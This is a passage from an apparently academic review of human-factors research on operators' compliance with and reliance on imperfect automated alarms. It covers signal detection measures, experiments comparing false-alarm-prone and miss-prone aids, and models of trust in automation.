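None of these measures shows much about whether the operator has stopped looking. In most criterion experiments, the participant has the evidence in front of her on every trial and nothing else to do. A second task, such as the tracking in Wickens and Colcombe's study, gives her another use for the attention that a silent alarm frees. If she tracks better while the alarm is silent than in a block without any alarm system, she is probably relying on it. This measure comes closest to what reliance means in a cockpit. However, tracking may also improve with practice, and a person may track badly because the second task is hard rather than because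 she is watching for traffic. Tracking scores also can't show how she would respond to a faint sign of trouble if she noticed one, which is what the criterion measures.

Confidence ratings are easy to collect, and subtracting a person's average rating without the aid from her average after an alert gives a kind of compliance score. The same subtraction with ratings after silence gives one for reliance. But a person may follow an aid without feeling any surer of her answer, or feel surer because the aid agreed with a decision she had already made. Wiczorek and colleagues later calculated compliance from both criteria and confidence in the same experiment. Over the session, the criteria-based measure rose, while the confidence-based measure fell to almost nothing.

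### Too few signals in the silence

Criterion differences can be imprecise because the hit rate after silence comes only from signals that the aid missed, and a good aid misses few. In the worked example, the aid misses 20 signals and the inspector catches 13 of them. Her reliance would have been 0.30 if she had caught 15, and 0.58 if she had caught 11. Since two items can change the result this much, it supports only weak conclusions about one person.

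Responses to an aid's errors are harder to measure when the aid is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to respond to. The strong aid in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback* missed about 10 faulty items in the 100 trials on which it stayed silent. One of the classifiers in Douer and Meyer's second experiment missed 0.4% of defective items, and a block of 50 trials contained 20 defects. Most participants would never encounter a miss, so their hit rate after silence could not be calculated. False-alarm rates after alerts are similarly hard to measure when an aid seldom gives a false alarm.

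A researcher can estimate the operator's criterion without using the hit rate by assuming that her d' is the same as in the unaided block. The criterion can then be calculated from her false-alarm rate alone, as c = −z(false-alarm rate) − d'/2. For the inspector after silence, this gives 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, almost the same as the full calculation. But the assumption rules out any drop in her attention when the aid is silent, which is one of the main things a researcher might want to know about reliance.

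### Rates of 0 and 1

With so few trials in some cells, an operator will often say yes to every trial in a cell or to none. The proportion of yes responses is then 1 or 0, where z is infinite, so c and d' can't be calculated in the normal way.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe two corrections. The more common one changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of signal or noise trials. The other, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts and 1 to both the signal-trial and noise-trial counts. Its advocates apply it to every participant, even those without extreme rates. In the worked example it would change compliance from 0.82 to 0.80 and reliance from 0.45 to 0.44.

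Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two corrections by simulating detectors with known d', using 10,000 runs for each combination of d', criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the other rule could err in either direction. Both were most biased when the criterion was extreme. For a detector with a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the more common correction gave an average estimate of 0.56 after 100 trials. Hautus studied d', but c is calculated from the same two z-values, and an operator who complies strongly with a reliable alarm has this sort of extreme criterion.

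Neither correction can recover a value that the data don't contain. Suppose a student says no after all 100 of the strong aid's silences, 10 of which hide a faulty item. The log-linear rule gives her a c of 2.1. If she did the same over 1,000 silences with the same share of faulty items, it would give her a c of 2.9. Her c depends on the length of the experiment, and a group average that includes several such people will partly depend on it too.

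Hautus recommends avoiding the problem by asking for graded ratings instead of a yes or no. A scale from "certainly intact" to "certainly defective" provides several possible cutoffs, and the researcher can merge neighbouring categories until none of the rates is 0 or 1. Ratings also let the researcher test whether the two curves are equally wide. Researchers can also pool the trials of several people, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise this only for people with similar sensitivity and bias. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models, which analyse all participants together while allowing them to differ. The model can then use the data from a person with only three silent signals, and it draws her estimate towards those of the rest of the group.

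### Learning between blocks

People get better with practice, so comparing an unaided block with a later aided one can overstate the aid's benefit. Wiczorek and colleagues alternated the two, with 40 trials alone, 100 with the aid, 40 alone and 100 with the aid. Among participants whose aid had one predictive value of only .75, most of the apparent benefit came from practice. Their average d' rose from 0.99 in the first block to 1.49 in the second, but it was still 1.41 in the third block, without the aid, and 1.46 in the fourth.

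Learning affects compliance and reliance even if the operator's habits stay the same, because the optimal values of both are inversely proportional to her sensitivity (d'). A rise in d' from 0.99 to 1.41 lowers both optimal values by about 30%. If a participant's compliance falls during an experiment, she may be losing trust in the aid, or she may have become good enough at the task to need it less.

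Practice before the recorded trials reduces the problem. Douer and Meyer told participants that the first 50 trials with each classifier were mainly for learning and that only their score in the next 50 would count. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback*, participants had 60 practice trials alone before the 60 baseline trials, then 80 practice trials with the aid before the final 200. But because they all worked alone first, any remaining improvement, or any boredom towards the end of the hour, would count as an effect of the aid. Giving half of the participants the aid first would balance this out, but they might carry the criteria they learned with the aid into the block meant to show how they behave without it.

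## Experiments with alarms prone to false alarms or to misses

Researchers often state the independence prediction more simply, as the claim that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe, who state it this way, call the loss of compliance the "cry-wolf" phenomenon. To test the prediction, researchers give one group an aid whose errors are mostly false alarms and another an aid whose errors are mostly misses, then measure compliance and reliance in each group.

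### Simulated drone flights

Dixon and Wickens reported an early test in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Pilots flew a simulated drone through a series of waypoints, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded when it detected a failure. The gauges had green and red zones, so checking them took little effort. A higher miss rate affected only the measures of reliance, but a higher false-alarm rate seemed to affect both compliance and reliance, though the evidence for its effect on reliance was statistically weak. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) attribute this weak evidence to insensitive measures of the pilots' performance on their other tasks.

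In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the experiment and recorded where the pilots looked. The 39 student pilots flew with no aid, a perfect aid, or one of two imperfect aids, and each pilot faced ten system failures. One imperfect aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three. The researchers treated more time spent looking at the gauges during routine flight as a sign of lower reliance, and a quick look at them after an alert as a sign of compliance.

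| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges, routine flight | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the ground image, routine flight | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

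(With the other two areas of the screen included, the viewing times add up to between 104% and 111% in each group, so they are safer for comparing groups than as exact shares.)

The effect on compliance was large. When an alert came while pilots were inspecting a target, those with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, nearly as long as unaided pilots took after a failure began. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid then spent another 7.5 seconds checking the gauges before they responded. In these busy periods, they detected fewer than half of the failures, although their aid had missed only one of the ten. Pilots with no aid detected 92%. In quieter periods, every group detected every failure.

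The false-alarm-prone aid also seemed to reduce reliance. Pilots who had it looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect aid, and hardly less than those with no aid. But this aid missed one failure, so pilots could not fully trust its silence and some extra checking was reasonable. The checking also took little time from the search for targets, since these pilots looked at the ground image almost as much as the perfect-aid group. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than those with no aid, but detected fewer failures in the busy periods.

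Dixon and colleagues cite two more drone simulations with similar results. In one, an imperfect aid helped pilots with the harder task of finding targets, and its false alarms disrupted their other work at least as much as its misses did. In the other, pilots supervised several drones.

### Aids with only one kind of error

A better test of whether false alarms reduce reliance needs an aid that never misses. Dixon and colleagues built one for an experiment they reported in 2006 and published in *Human Factors* in 2007. They also added a tracking task that they could score continuously. Each participant with an imperfect aid encountered 32 errors, all of the same kind, whereas earlier studies had typically included two or three.

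The 32 students worked in four groups of eight. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target in the upper part of the screen while monitoring a gauge in the lower part. The researchers had deliberately made the gauge hard to read. A bar showed the thousands and a needle showed the hundreds, and students had to check whether the total was within a permitted range that changed on every trial, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. If the total was outside the range, the system had failed and they had to press a key.

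Each student completed 20 practice trials and then 80 recorded trials of 30 seconds each, half of which included a failure. Failures and false alarms always occurred between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. The aid's alert was a synthesized voice saying "one". At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly.

The perfect aid made no errors. The false-alarm-prone aid had 40 hits, 32 false alarms and 8 correct rejections, and the miss-prone aid had 8 hits, 32 misses and 40 correct rejections. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of .56 and an NPV of 1, and the miss-prone aid had a PPV of 1 and an NPV of .56. Under the norm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid should have relied on silence, and students with the miss-prone aid should have complied with alerts, as fully as students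 with the perfect aid.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' of the students' decisions | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time to true alarms | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| True alerts accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alerts accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
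| Correct silences accepted | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Misses accepted | – | – | – | 5% |

The table reverses the first two tracking figures because the report appears to have swapped them. Its text gives an error of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid, yet describes tracking as better with the perfect aid. The t value (the difference divided by its standard error) for the comparison between the unaided group and the two imperfect-aid groups also supports a swap. The report gives it as 2.55. Based on the average within-group spread implied by the report's overall test, t should be about 2.7 if the unaided mean is 131 and about 3.8 if it is 98. The main result does not depend on this, since the error with the false-alarm-prone aid is far above both figures.

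Misses had no visible effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no aid took to notice a failure.

The evidence about reliance comes from the tracking scores, which the researchers recorded only from the start of each trial until a failure or an alarm. With an aid that never misses, a student can ignore the gauge during that time and concentrate on the ball. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid evidently did not, because their tracking error was well over twice that of the perfect-aid group. The difference remained when the researchers compared only trials with neither a failure nor an alarm, although each student with the false-alarm-prone aid had just eight of those.

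Tracking was also poor with the miss-prone aid, but the report gives no separate test of that group against the perfect-aid or unaided group. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms can harm tracking, but not that they harm it more than misses do. The evidence that false alarms are worse overall comes from the gauge task, where students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than those with the miss-prone aid.

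Unlike the tracking scores, the students' decisions after silence barely differed between the groups. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 92% of its correct silences, and students with the perfect aid accepted 93%. If the researchers had recorded only yes-or-no answers, they would have found no effect of false alarms on reliance. The false alarms instead changed how the students divided their attention while they waited.

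Dixon and colleagues cite the students' slow responses, and their acceptance of only about a third of the false alerts, as signs of low compliance. The contingent criterion model implies that they should have accepted far fewer. This aid sounded on 80% of the trials with no failure, so an alert raised the odds of a failure only from 1 to 1.25. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal operator with the unaided group's d' of 3.03 would accept about 94% of the true alerts and 7% of the false ones. The students accepted 93% and 35%, which corresponds to a d' of only about 1.9 after an alert. They took longer over each alert than the model of a trusting operator would suggest and then judged the gauge worse than people who had no aid, so they would have done better to ignore the alarm.

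Participants whose aid gave false alarms probably had good reason for some of their gauge-checking during silence. The researchers told them that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that its threshold was set low, but a low threshold doesn't guarantee that an aid never misses. Even after 40 failures without a miss, a true miss rate of up to about 7% would be plausible. The perfect-aid group also saw no misses, but the researchers had told them from the start that their aid was perfectly reliable. The instructions, rather than the false alarms, could therefore explain part of the gap in tracking between the two groups.

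### Effects in both directions

In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (Rice, 2009), participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was right on 55% to 100% of trials and erred either by false alarms or by misses. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. All four effects were statistically significant.

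This differs from Dixon and colleagues' finding that a miss-prone aid did not reduce compliance. Misses can lower the PPV as well as the NPV, so a small loss of compliance is not necessarily a mistake.

Rice concluded that false alarms mainly affect compliance and misses mainly affect reliance, though each also has a weaker general effect on the other response. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009), which describes a similar search for enemy targets, compares four theories and claims conclusive evidence that only a theory with multiple processes fits the behaviour. Dixon and colleagues are more cautious about their own data, noting that a single underlying process could still produce a pattern in which one kind of error affects a response and the other does not.

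### Aids that make both kinds of error

Most real alarms produce both false alarms and misses. An aid that makes only one kind of error might also make the difference between its alerts and its silences unusually obvious. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore gave each of their four aids both kinds of error, with one predictive value at .90 and the other at either .75 or .95.

Sixty students at Ben-Gurion University, 15 for each aid, looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits. They gained ten points for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and received feedback after every trial. The aid showed a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue, so the researchers measured reliance as the response to an explicit all-clear rather than to the absence of an alarm.

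The PPV had a clear effect on reliance (p = .004). When it was .95, the green cue made students more inclined to answer no. When it was .75, reliance calculated from the criteria was not distinguishable from zero, even though the green cue was right nine times in ten in both groups (NPV = .90). Given this NPV and the d' that students reached without the aid, the optimal reliance was at least 1.5 for both groups. The students with the lower PPV failed to use good information from the green cue because the red cue was often wrong.

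Changing the NPV from .75 to .95 had no detectable effect on compliance, which was above zero at both levels.

In a fuller analysis of the same experiment, the researchers also compared response times. The green cue sped up correct "no target" answers by 0.94 seconds when the PPV was .95 and by 0.42 seconds when it was .75. They describe the smaller effect as practically no reliance, but its standard error was only 0.16 seconds, so it was clearly above zero. By this measure, the lower PPV roughly halved reliance.

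The students seem to have given the accuracy of the alerts special weight, rather than simply depending more on a better aid. Raising the PPV from .75 to .95 increased the aid's d' from 1.93 to 3.03, and raising the NPV from .75 to .95 increased it by the same amount. If only the aid's overall quality had mattered, compliance should have risen with the NPV just as reliance rose with the PPV.

That inference depends on the NPV having no effect on compliance, which an experiment with groups of 15 cannot establish. With groups that small, the difference between two groups has to be a little over one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected. The effect of the PPV on reliance was about that large. An effect of the NPV on compliance half as large would have gone undetected about two times in three. The researchers also analysed compliance and reliance separately, and finding one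 significant effect and one non-significant effect doesn't show that the two effects differ. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can reduce reliance, but much weaker evidence that misses don't affect compliance.

### Experiments that found no extra harm from false alarms

In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tried to replicate the finding that people use an aid less when it is prone to false alarms than when it is prone to misses. They also tested a possible explanation, that people prefer an aid that shares their own bias. Participants searched for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task, either alone or with an aid prone to false alarms or to misses. Points encouraged some participants to report a target readily, others to report one only on strong evidence, and the rest to be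 neutral.

Participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone aid, whatever their own bias. The norm would suggest this result, since a miss-prone aid's alerts are more likely to be true. But neither accuracy nor response times showed that false alarms harmed performance more than misses in general. Bartlett (2018), whose thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* includes this experiment, concludes that the greater harm from false alarms may be less robust than earlier work suggested.

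The aid in this experiment was right 95% of the time. If half of the bags contained a target and all of the aid's errors were false alarms, its PPV would be .91, compared with .56 for the false-alarm-prone aid of Dixon and colleagues. Bartlett's participants may have met too few false alarms to lose faith in the aid's other answers. False alarms could therefore still have a real effect that appears only when they are frequent, but the result counts against a general rule that a false alarm does more harm than a miss.

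In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton changed only the aid's threshold and kept its sensitivity constant. Sixty students steered a simulated mining drill by keeping the mouse inside a moving box, and had to switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was ready to go. The aid sounded a tone when it detected a ready cart. Each student used one of four aids, all with a d' of 2.32. The aids' hit rates were 91%, 85%, 75% and 67%, with false-alarm rates of 15%, 10%, 5% and 3%, respectively.

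The researchers found no evidence that false alarms reduced compliance. Students with the 15% aid did not ignore more tones or respond more slowly. On average, students switched windows after 97% of the tones, with no reliable difference between the aids. The researchers also found no evidence that misses reduced reliance, because students with the 67% aid did not check the cart more often without a tone. The only difference was that students switched more often after tones when there were more tones.

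The payoffs explain much of this. Tracking earned 3 minerals a second, and sending off a ready cart earned 100. If a look at the cart took two seconds, it cost 6 minerals, so it was worth making even if only one tone in ten was true. Students lost 50 minerals for responding to a cart that wasn't ready, but they always saw the cart before they responded, so a false alarm need cost them no more than the look. Zuniga and colleagues themselves suggest that the low cost of checking explains why the students took so little notice of the aid's errors, and they planned to raise it. The number of unprompted checks also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of about 39 within groups, so a sizeable difference between groups of 15 could have escaped detection. (Readers who go back to this paper should know that its summary of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues swaps the meanings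 of compliance and reliance.)

### Extreme error rates and frequent events

Most of the experiments in which false alarms reduced reliance used aids whose alerts were often wrong. Nearly half of the alerts were false in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, as were a quarter in the lower-PPV condition of the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, and three of the twelve from the false-alarm-prone aid in the eye-tracking study. Bartlett's experiment used a much more accurate aid and found no such asymmetry. This suggests that false alarms affect reliance only once they make up a substantial share of the alerts, but the experiments differ in many other ways, so the idea needs a direct test with one task and several levels of PPV.

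In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, or about once every 33 seconds. Its alerts were both unreliable and very frequent, and the design cannot separate the effects of the two. Because failures occurred on half of the trials, an aid that never missed one could have a positive predictive value (PPV) as low as .56 only by sounding on almost every trial. Where events are rare, an alarm can be quiet most of the day and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. The laboratory result may therefore exaggerate how much such an alarm disrupts other work, and it is weak evidence of how far people would come to disbelieve it.

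Frequent events also make misses unusually easy to learn about. Students with the miss-prone aid experienced 32 misses in 40 minutes, and a flash at the end of the trial marked each one they had failed to catch. A pilot whose carburettor alarm misses one icing event in five might fly for years before she encounters a miss, and she might not recognise it if the ice melts before the engine falters. People in these experiments relied less on the aid because they saw it miss events, and a pilot who has never seen a miss doesn't have that reason to check her engine, even if her alarm misses as large a share of events as the aid did.

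## Why false alarms also reduce reliance

False alarms give people an obvious reason to act more slowly on the next alert, but it is less clear why they also make people less willing to leave things alone when the alarm is silent. People may partly be responding sensibly to a lower NPV, since extra false alarms usually reduce it. But Wiczorek and colleagues kept the NPV at .90 and still found less reliance when the PPV was low, so a lower NPV can't be the whole explanation.

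### Interruptions and early looks

Dixon and colleagues raise the possibility that alarms are distracting, because a sudden sound captures attention and their false-alarm-prone aid sounded almost twice as often as the perfect one. If distraction explains the poor tracking, true alarms should harm it as much as false ones do, and the harm should disappear when both aids sound equally often.

The evidence that false alarms reduce reliance is mixed. In a dissertation on alarms in a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe reports that aids with higher false-alarm rates led to poorer performance on the concurrent task. But when Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of a similar alert, the average tracking error fell from 274 to 245. They attribute this to greater reliance on an alert that now missed fewer conflicts. They also found a hint of distraction, since tracking at the lower threshold was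 slightly worse when the alert was spoken than when it was visual, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Most alerts were still true at the lower threshold, so the experiment didn't test what happens when most are false.

Distraction is a poor explanation for the two clearest cases of false alarms reducing reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only before any alarm in each trial, and the alarm in the previous trial had come at least 18 seconds before that trial ended. That alarm was unlikely to still be interrupting the students, although they may have been preparing for the next one. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, a red or green cue appeared on every aided trial, so both groups saw the same number of cues. Participants also had no second task for the cues to distract them from.

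Another possibility is that operators look at the raw data early to prepare for the next alert. A pilot with an oversensitive carburettor alarm might glance at her gauges during a silence because she expects to judge another doubtful alert soon, not because she thinks the alarm has missed ice. This should help her decide faster when the alert comes. But Dixon and colleagues found that students with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer to respond to a true alert than unaided students took to notice a failure. The students may have looked early and then checked again, so the response times don't rule this explanation out. It can't account for Wiczorek and colleagues' result, though, because their picture appeared two seconds after the cue, so participants had nothing to look at beforehand.

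Under both explanations, the operator may trust that silence means nothing is wrong. If so, designers might restore her performance on other tasks by making alerts less frequent or gentler, while proof that the aid never misses would help little.

### Are false alarms just easier to notice?

An operator usually discovers a false alarm as soon as she checks it, but she may not notice a miss until much later, if at all. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people come to see the whole aid as error-prone. If so, false alarms should lose their special effect when misses are just as easy to notice.

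Rice and McCarley tested this in 2011 with a simulated baggage X-ray task. The aid displayed its judgment as a text message at the start of every trial, and a second message gave people feedback afterward, so misses were as visible as false alarms. In the first experiment, false alarms still led to poorer performance and less use of the aid than misses did. In the second, the researchers presented the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments, and the difference between the effects of the two errors became smaller. They concluded that people give false alarms more weight than misses even when both are equally visible, and that designers can reduce this weight by changing the wording.

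The first of these results may not be robust. Bartlett and McCarley tried to replicate it and found no general difference between the two kinds of error, although their participants did report targets faster with the miss-prone aid.

Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment also counts against the idea that visibility alone explains the effect. Both cues were visible, and students learned after every trial whether their answer was right. The predictive values imply that in each block of 100 trials, the group with a PPV of .75 met about 15 false alarms and 4 misses, and the group with an NPV of .75 met about 4 false alarms and 15 misses. The errors were equally visible and equally numerous in both groups, but the low PPV reduced reliance, while the low NPV had no detectable effect on compliance.

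In their fuller analysis, the researchers suggest that people may still pay more attention to alerts than to all-clears, and so remember the failures of alerts more vividly. A memory test might refute this explanation, though no change to the display could. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey had participants fill in a table of how many correct and incorrect alarms and non-alarms they had experienced, but used the answers only to work out how reliable participants thought the alarms were. The same table could show whether people overestimate false alarms relative to misses.

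### Fear of missing something

Wiczorek and colleagues also propose that people are more afraid of failing to act in an emergency than of acting needlessly. False alarms as well as misses would then make them unwilling to depend on the aid's silence. Compliance would fall less, because acting on a doubtful alert feels safe.

This fear of misses can't explain the effect by itself, because a constant fear cancels out when researchers subtract the unaided criterion, and the students in the two PPV groups faced the same payoffs. There must also be a general loss of confidence in the aid. The fear then explains why this loss affects reliance more than compliance.

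Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in support. Compliance fell by about 25% when the PPV dropped from .90 to .70, and reliance fell by about the same amount when the NPV dropped only from .98 to .93. They conclude that a few misses do disproportionate harm.

The contingent criterion model suggests otherwise, because in that model an operator's response to a cue depends on the odds that the cue is right. The drop in PPV changed those odds from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of 3.9. The drop in NPV changed them from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1, a factor of 3.7. An ideal operator would shift her log-beta by almost the same amount in both cases. Similar losses of compliance and reliance are therefore weak evidence that operators especially fear omissions.

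A more direct test measured which cues people chose to verify. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students a blurred grid of digits for one second, with a cue about whether it contained a 3. The students could answer at once or give up two points to see the grid for another three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

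Each student had one of three aids:

| Aid | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | .80 | .80 |
| False-alarm-prone | .60 | .80 |
| Miss-prone | .80 | .60 |

The researchers told some students they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which gave red "target" and green "no target" cues. They told the others they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which gave dark and light blue cues. The points were the same in both versions.

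Students re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even with the neutral aid. The cancer story increased re-checking, especially of "no target" cues and among students with the false-alarm-prone aid. Those students often re-checked both kinds of cue, although their "no target" cue was as reliable as the neutral aid's. In the tissue version, they re-checked both much less. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that people try to avoid omissions.

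The effect of the cancer story is the best evidence for their view, because the story changed what a miss seemed to mean without changing its consequences. The preference for re-checking "no target" cues is weaker evidence, because it also appeared with the neutral aid in the tissue version, where neither error was obviously an omission. The researchers suggest that looking for a 3 still felt like detecting something. A simpler explanation is that a glimpse of a 3 settles the question, but failing to see one in a second does not, so people have more reason to look again when the digit seems absent.

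The pattern for the false-alarm-prone aid comes from comparing averages. The statistical tests didn't show that the three aids had different effects on the two cues, either overall or under one of the stories.

### One kind of trust or two

Perhaps operators have a single overall opinion of an aid, and any error lowers it. A student who has seen only a few green cues could sensibly estimate their accuracy from the aid's overall record. But by the end of the second aided block, Wiczorek and colleagues' low-PPV group would have seen about 77 green cues, of which only about 8 were wrong. The researchers still found no reliable increase in reliance between the two blocks.

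If people form a single opinion of an alarm, misses should presumably reduce compliance too. Rice found this in 2009, but neither Dixon and colleagues nor Wiczorek and colleagues did. These results may suggest, but do not prove, that compliance and reliance depend on separate kinds of trust, one in alerts and one in silence.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a single quantity, trust, can produce the whole asymmetry if reliance needs more of it than compliance does. Suppose a pilot's trust in her carburettor alarm ranges from 0 to 100. She ignores the engine gauges during silence only if her trust is above 80, but she applies heat at every alert as long as it is above 40. If misses lower her trust to 60, she will start checking the gauges but still obey every alert. If false alarms lower it to 30, she will check the gauges and also ignore some alerts. Dixon and colleagues, citing a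 1988 paper by Dunn and Kirsner, were cautious about their own data for this reason.

It would be more informative to find a crossed result, where people comply less with a false-alarm-prone aid than with a miss-prone one but rely on it more. If more trust never makes anyone comply or rely less, a single level of trust can't explain this result, because lower compliance would mean lower trust, which can't produce higher reliance. Rice's 2009 results roughly fit this pattern, since false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

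Dixon and colleagues' own data also contain a crossed result. Students accepted fewer true alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid than from the miss-prone one, but they accepted more of its correct silences. The difference in silences just misses the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test (t = 2.14, 13 degrees of freedom). Tracking, the study's other measure of reliance, did not show this pattern.

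A clear crossing would show that people respond to something besides their overall opinion of the aid. That might simply be knowledge of which cue is wrong more often, so the result would not prove that there are two kinds of trust.

In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) examined people's trust in a signalling system. The 88 participants worked on a flight simulation while responding to the system, which was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. It was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others. Half worked under high risk and half under low risk. They rated their trust in the system's performance, in the process by which it worked and in its purpose.

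Lower reliability reduced compliance only in the false-alarm-prone group and reliance only in the miss-prone group, so participants' behaviour showed the independence that other experiments had failed to find. Chancey also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Under high risk, trust linked the false-alarm rate to compliance through ratings of purpose and to reliance through ratings of process. Under low risk, trust linked it to neither. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the trust ratings at either level of risk.

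False alarms affected reliance through trust but had no clear overall effect on reliance. This can happen if something else offsets the loss of trust. For example, participants may also have learned that a system prone to false alarms rarely misses anything. A more serious limit of the analysis is that Chancey measured trust but did not manipulate it. Participants who had become cautious for some other reason may have given lower trust ratings to match their behaviour.

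Chancey concludes that compliance and reliance do not reflect two independent kinds of trust. The results suggest that false alarms can affect both responses by changing a person's overall opinion of the system, at least when the stakes seem high, while misses reduce reliance more directly. For example, a pilot who knows that her alarm misses ice has a reason to check the engine, whatever she thinks of the alarm in general.

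Wiczorek and Manzey's results also suggest that trust does not always explain how an alarm's reliability affects behavior. Their 56 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant and could not check whether an alarm was true. How often they responded to alarms depended on how reliable they thought the alarms were, but their trust ratings did not explain this relationship. Trust was lowest when half of the alarms were true, and higher when only a tenth were. The researchers suggest that the ratings mainly reflected predictability, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is predictable. However, they measured trust in the alarms with only one rating and studied only compliance.

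### Distrust that spreads to other alarms

If a false alarm can make people doubt the same device's silence, it might also make them doubt other devices. Keller and Rice examined this in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), where participants flew a simulated drone and monitored two gauges, each with its own aid. According to the summary in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), a poor aid on one gauge affected participants' use of a perfect aid on the other, which suggests that they did not judge each aid separately. A later experiment with four gauges found the same effect when the poor aid's errors were misses.

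Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice describe the same arrangement in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were always right. Both false alarms and misses from the poor aid reduced people's use of the perfect ones, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more. False alarms on one gauge therefore made people less willing to accept silence on another, which is hard to explain unless they were judging the panel partly as a whole.

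When one aid is faulty, it can be reasonable to trust the others somewhat less, because aids on one panel may share a manufacturer, a power supply or a maintenance crew. But someone who averaged the reliability of all eight aids would still have expected each to be right about 96% of the time.

Feelings may contribute as well. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine an airline flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks and in unrelated equipment, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second survey, of 120 people, found a similar effect for a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the equipment that had not failed. However, people were rating imagined events, and neither survey included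 a miss, so the surveys can't show whether a miss would spread less distrust than a false alarm.

In *An affect-trust (A-T) model with regards to technological errors*, Schwark and Rice found that feelings accounted for almost all of the link between a smoke detector's errors and people's trust in it, for both misses and false alarms. So misses annoy people too, though false alarms may annoy them more.

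It is less clear whether people judge devices as a group outside the laboratory. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still treat it as an open question whether a driver who loses trust in a car's adaptive cruise control will also lose trust in its other automated systems.

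## Rare events and alarms that are mostly wrong

Even an accurate alarm is wrong most of the times it sounds if the event is rare enough. Suppose an event occurs in 1 case in 1,000, and an aid sounds for 99% of the events and for only 1% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases, the expected counts are:

| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Alarm is silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

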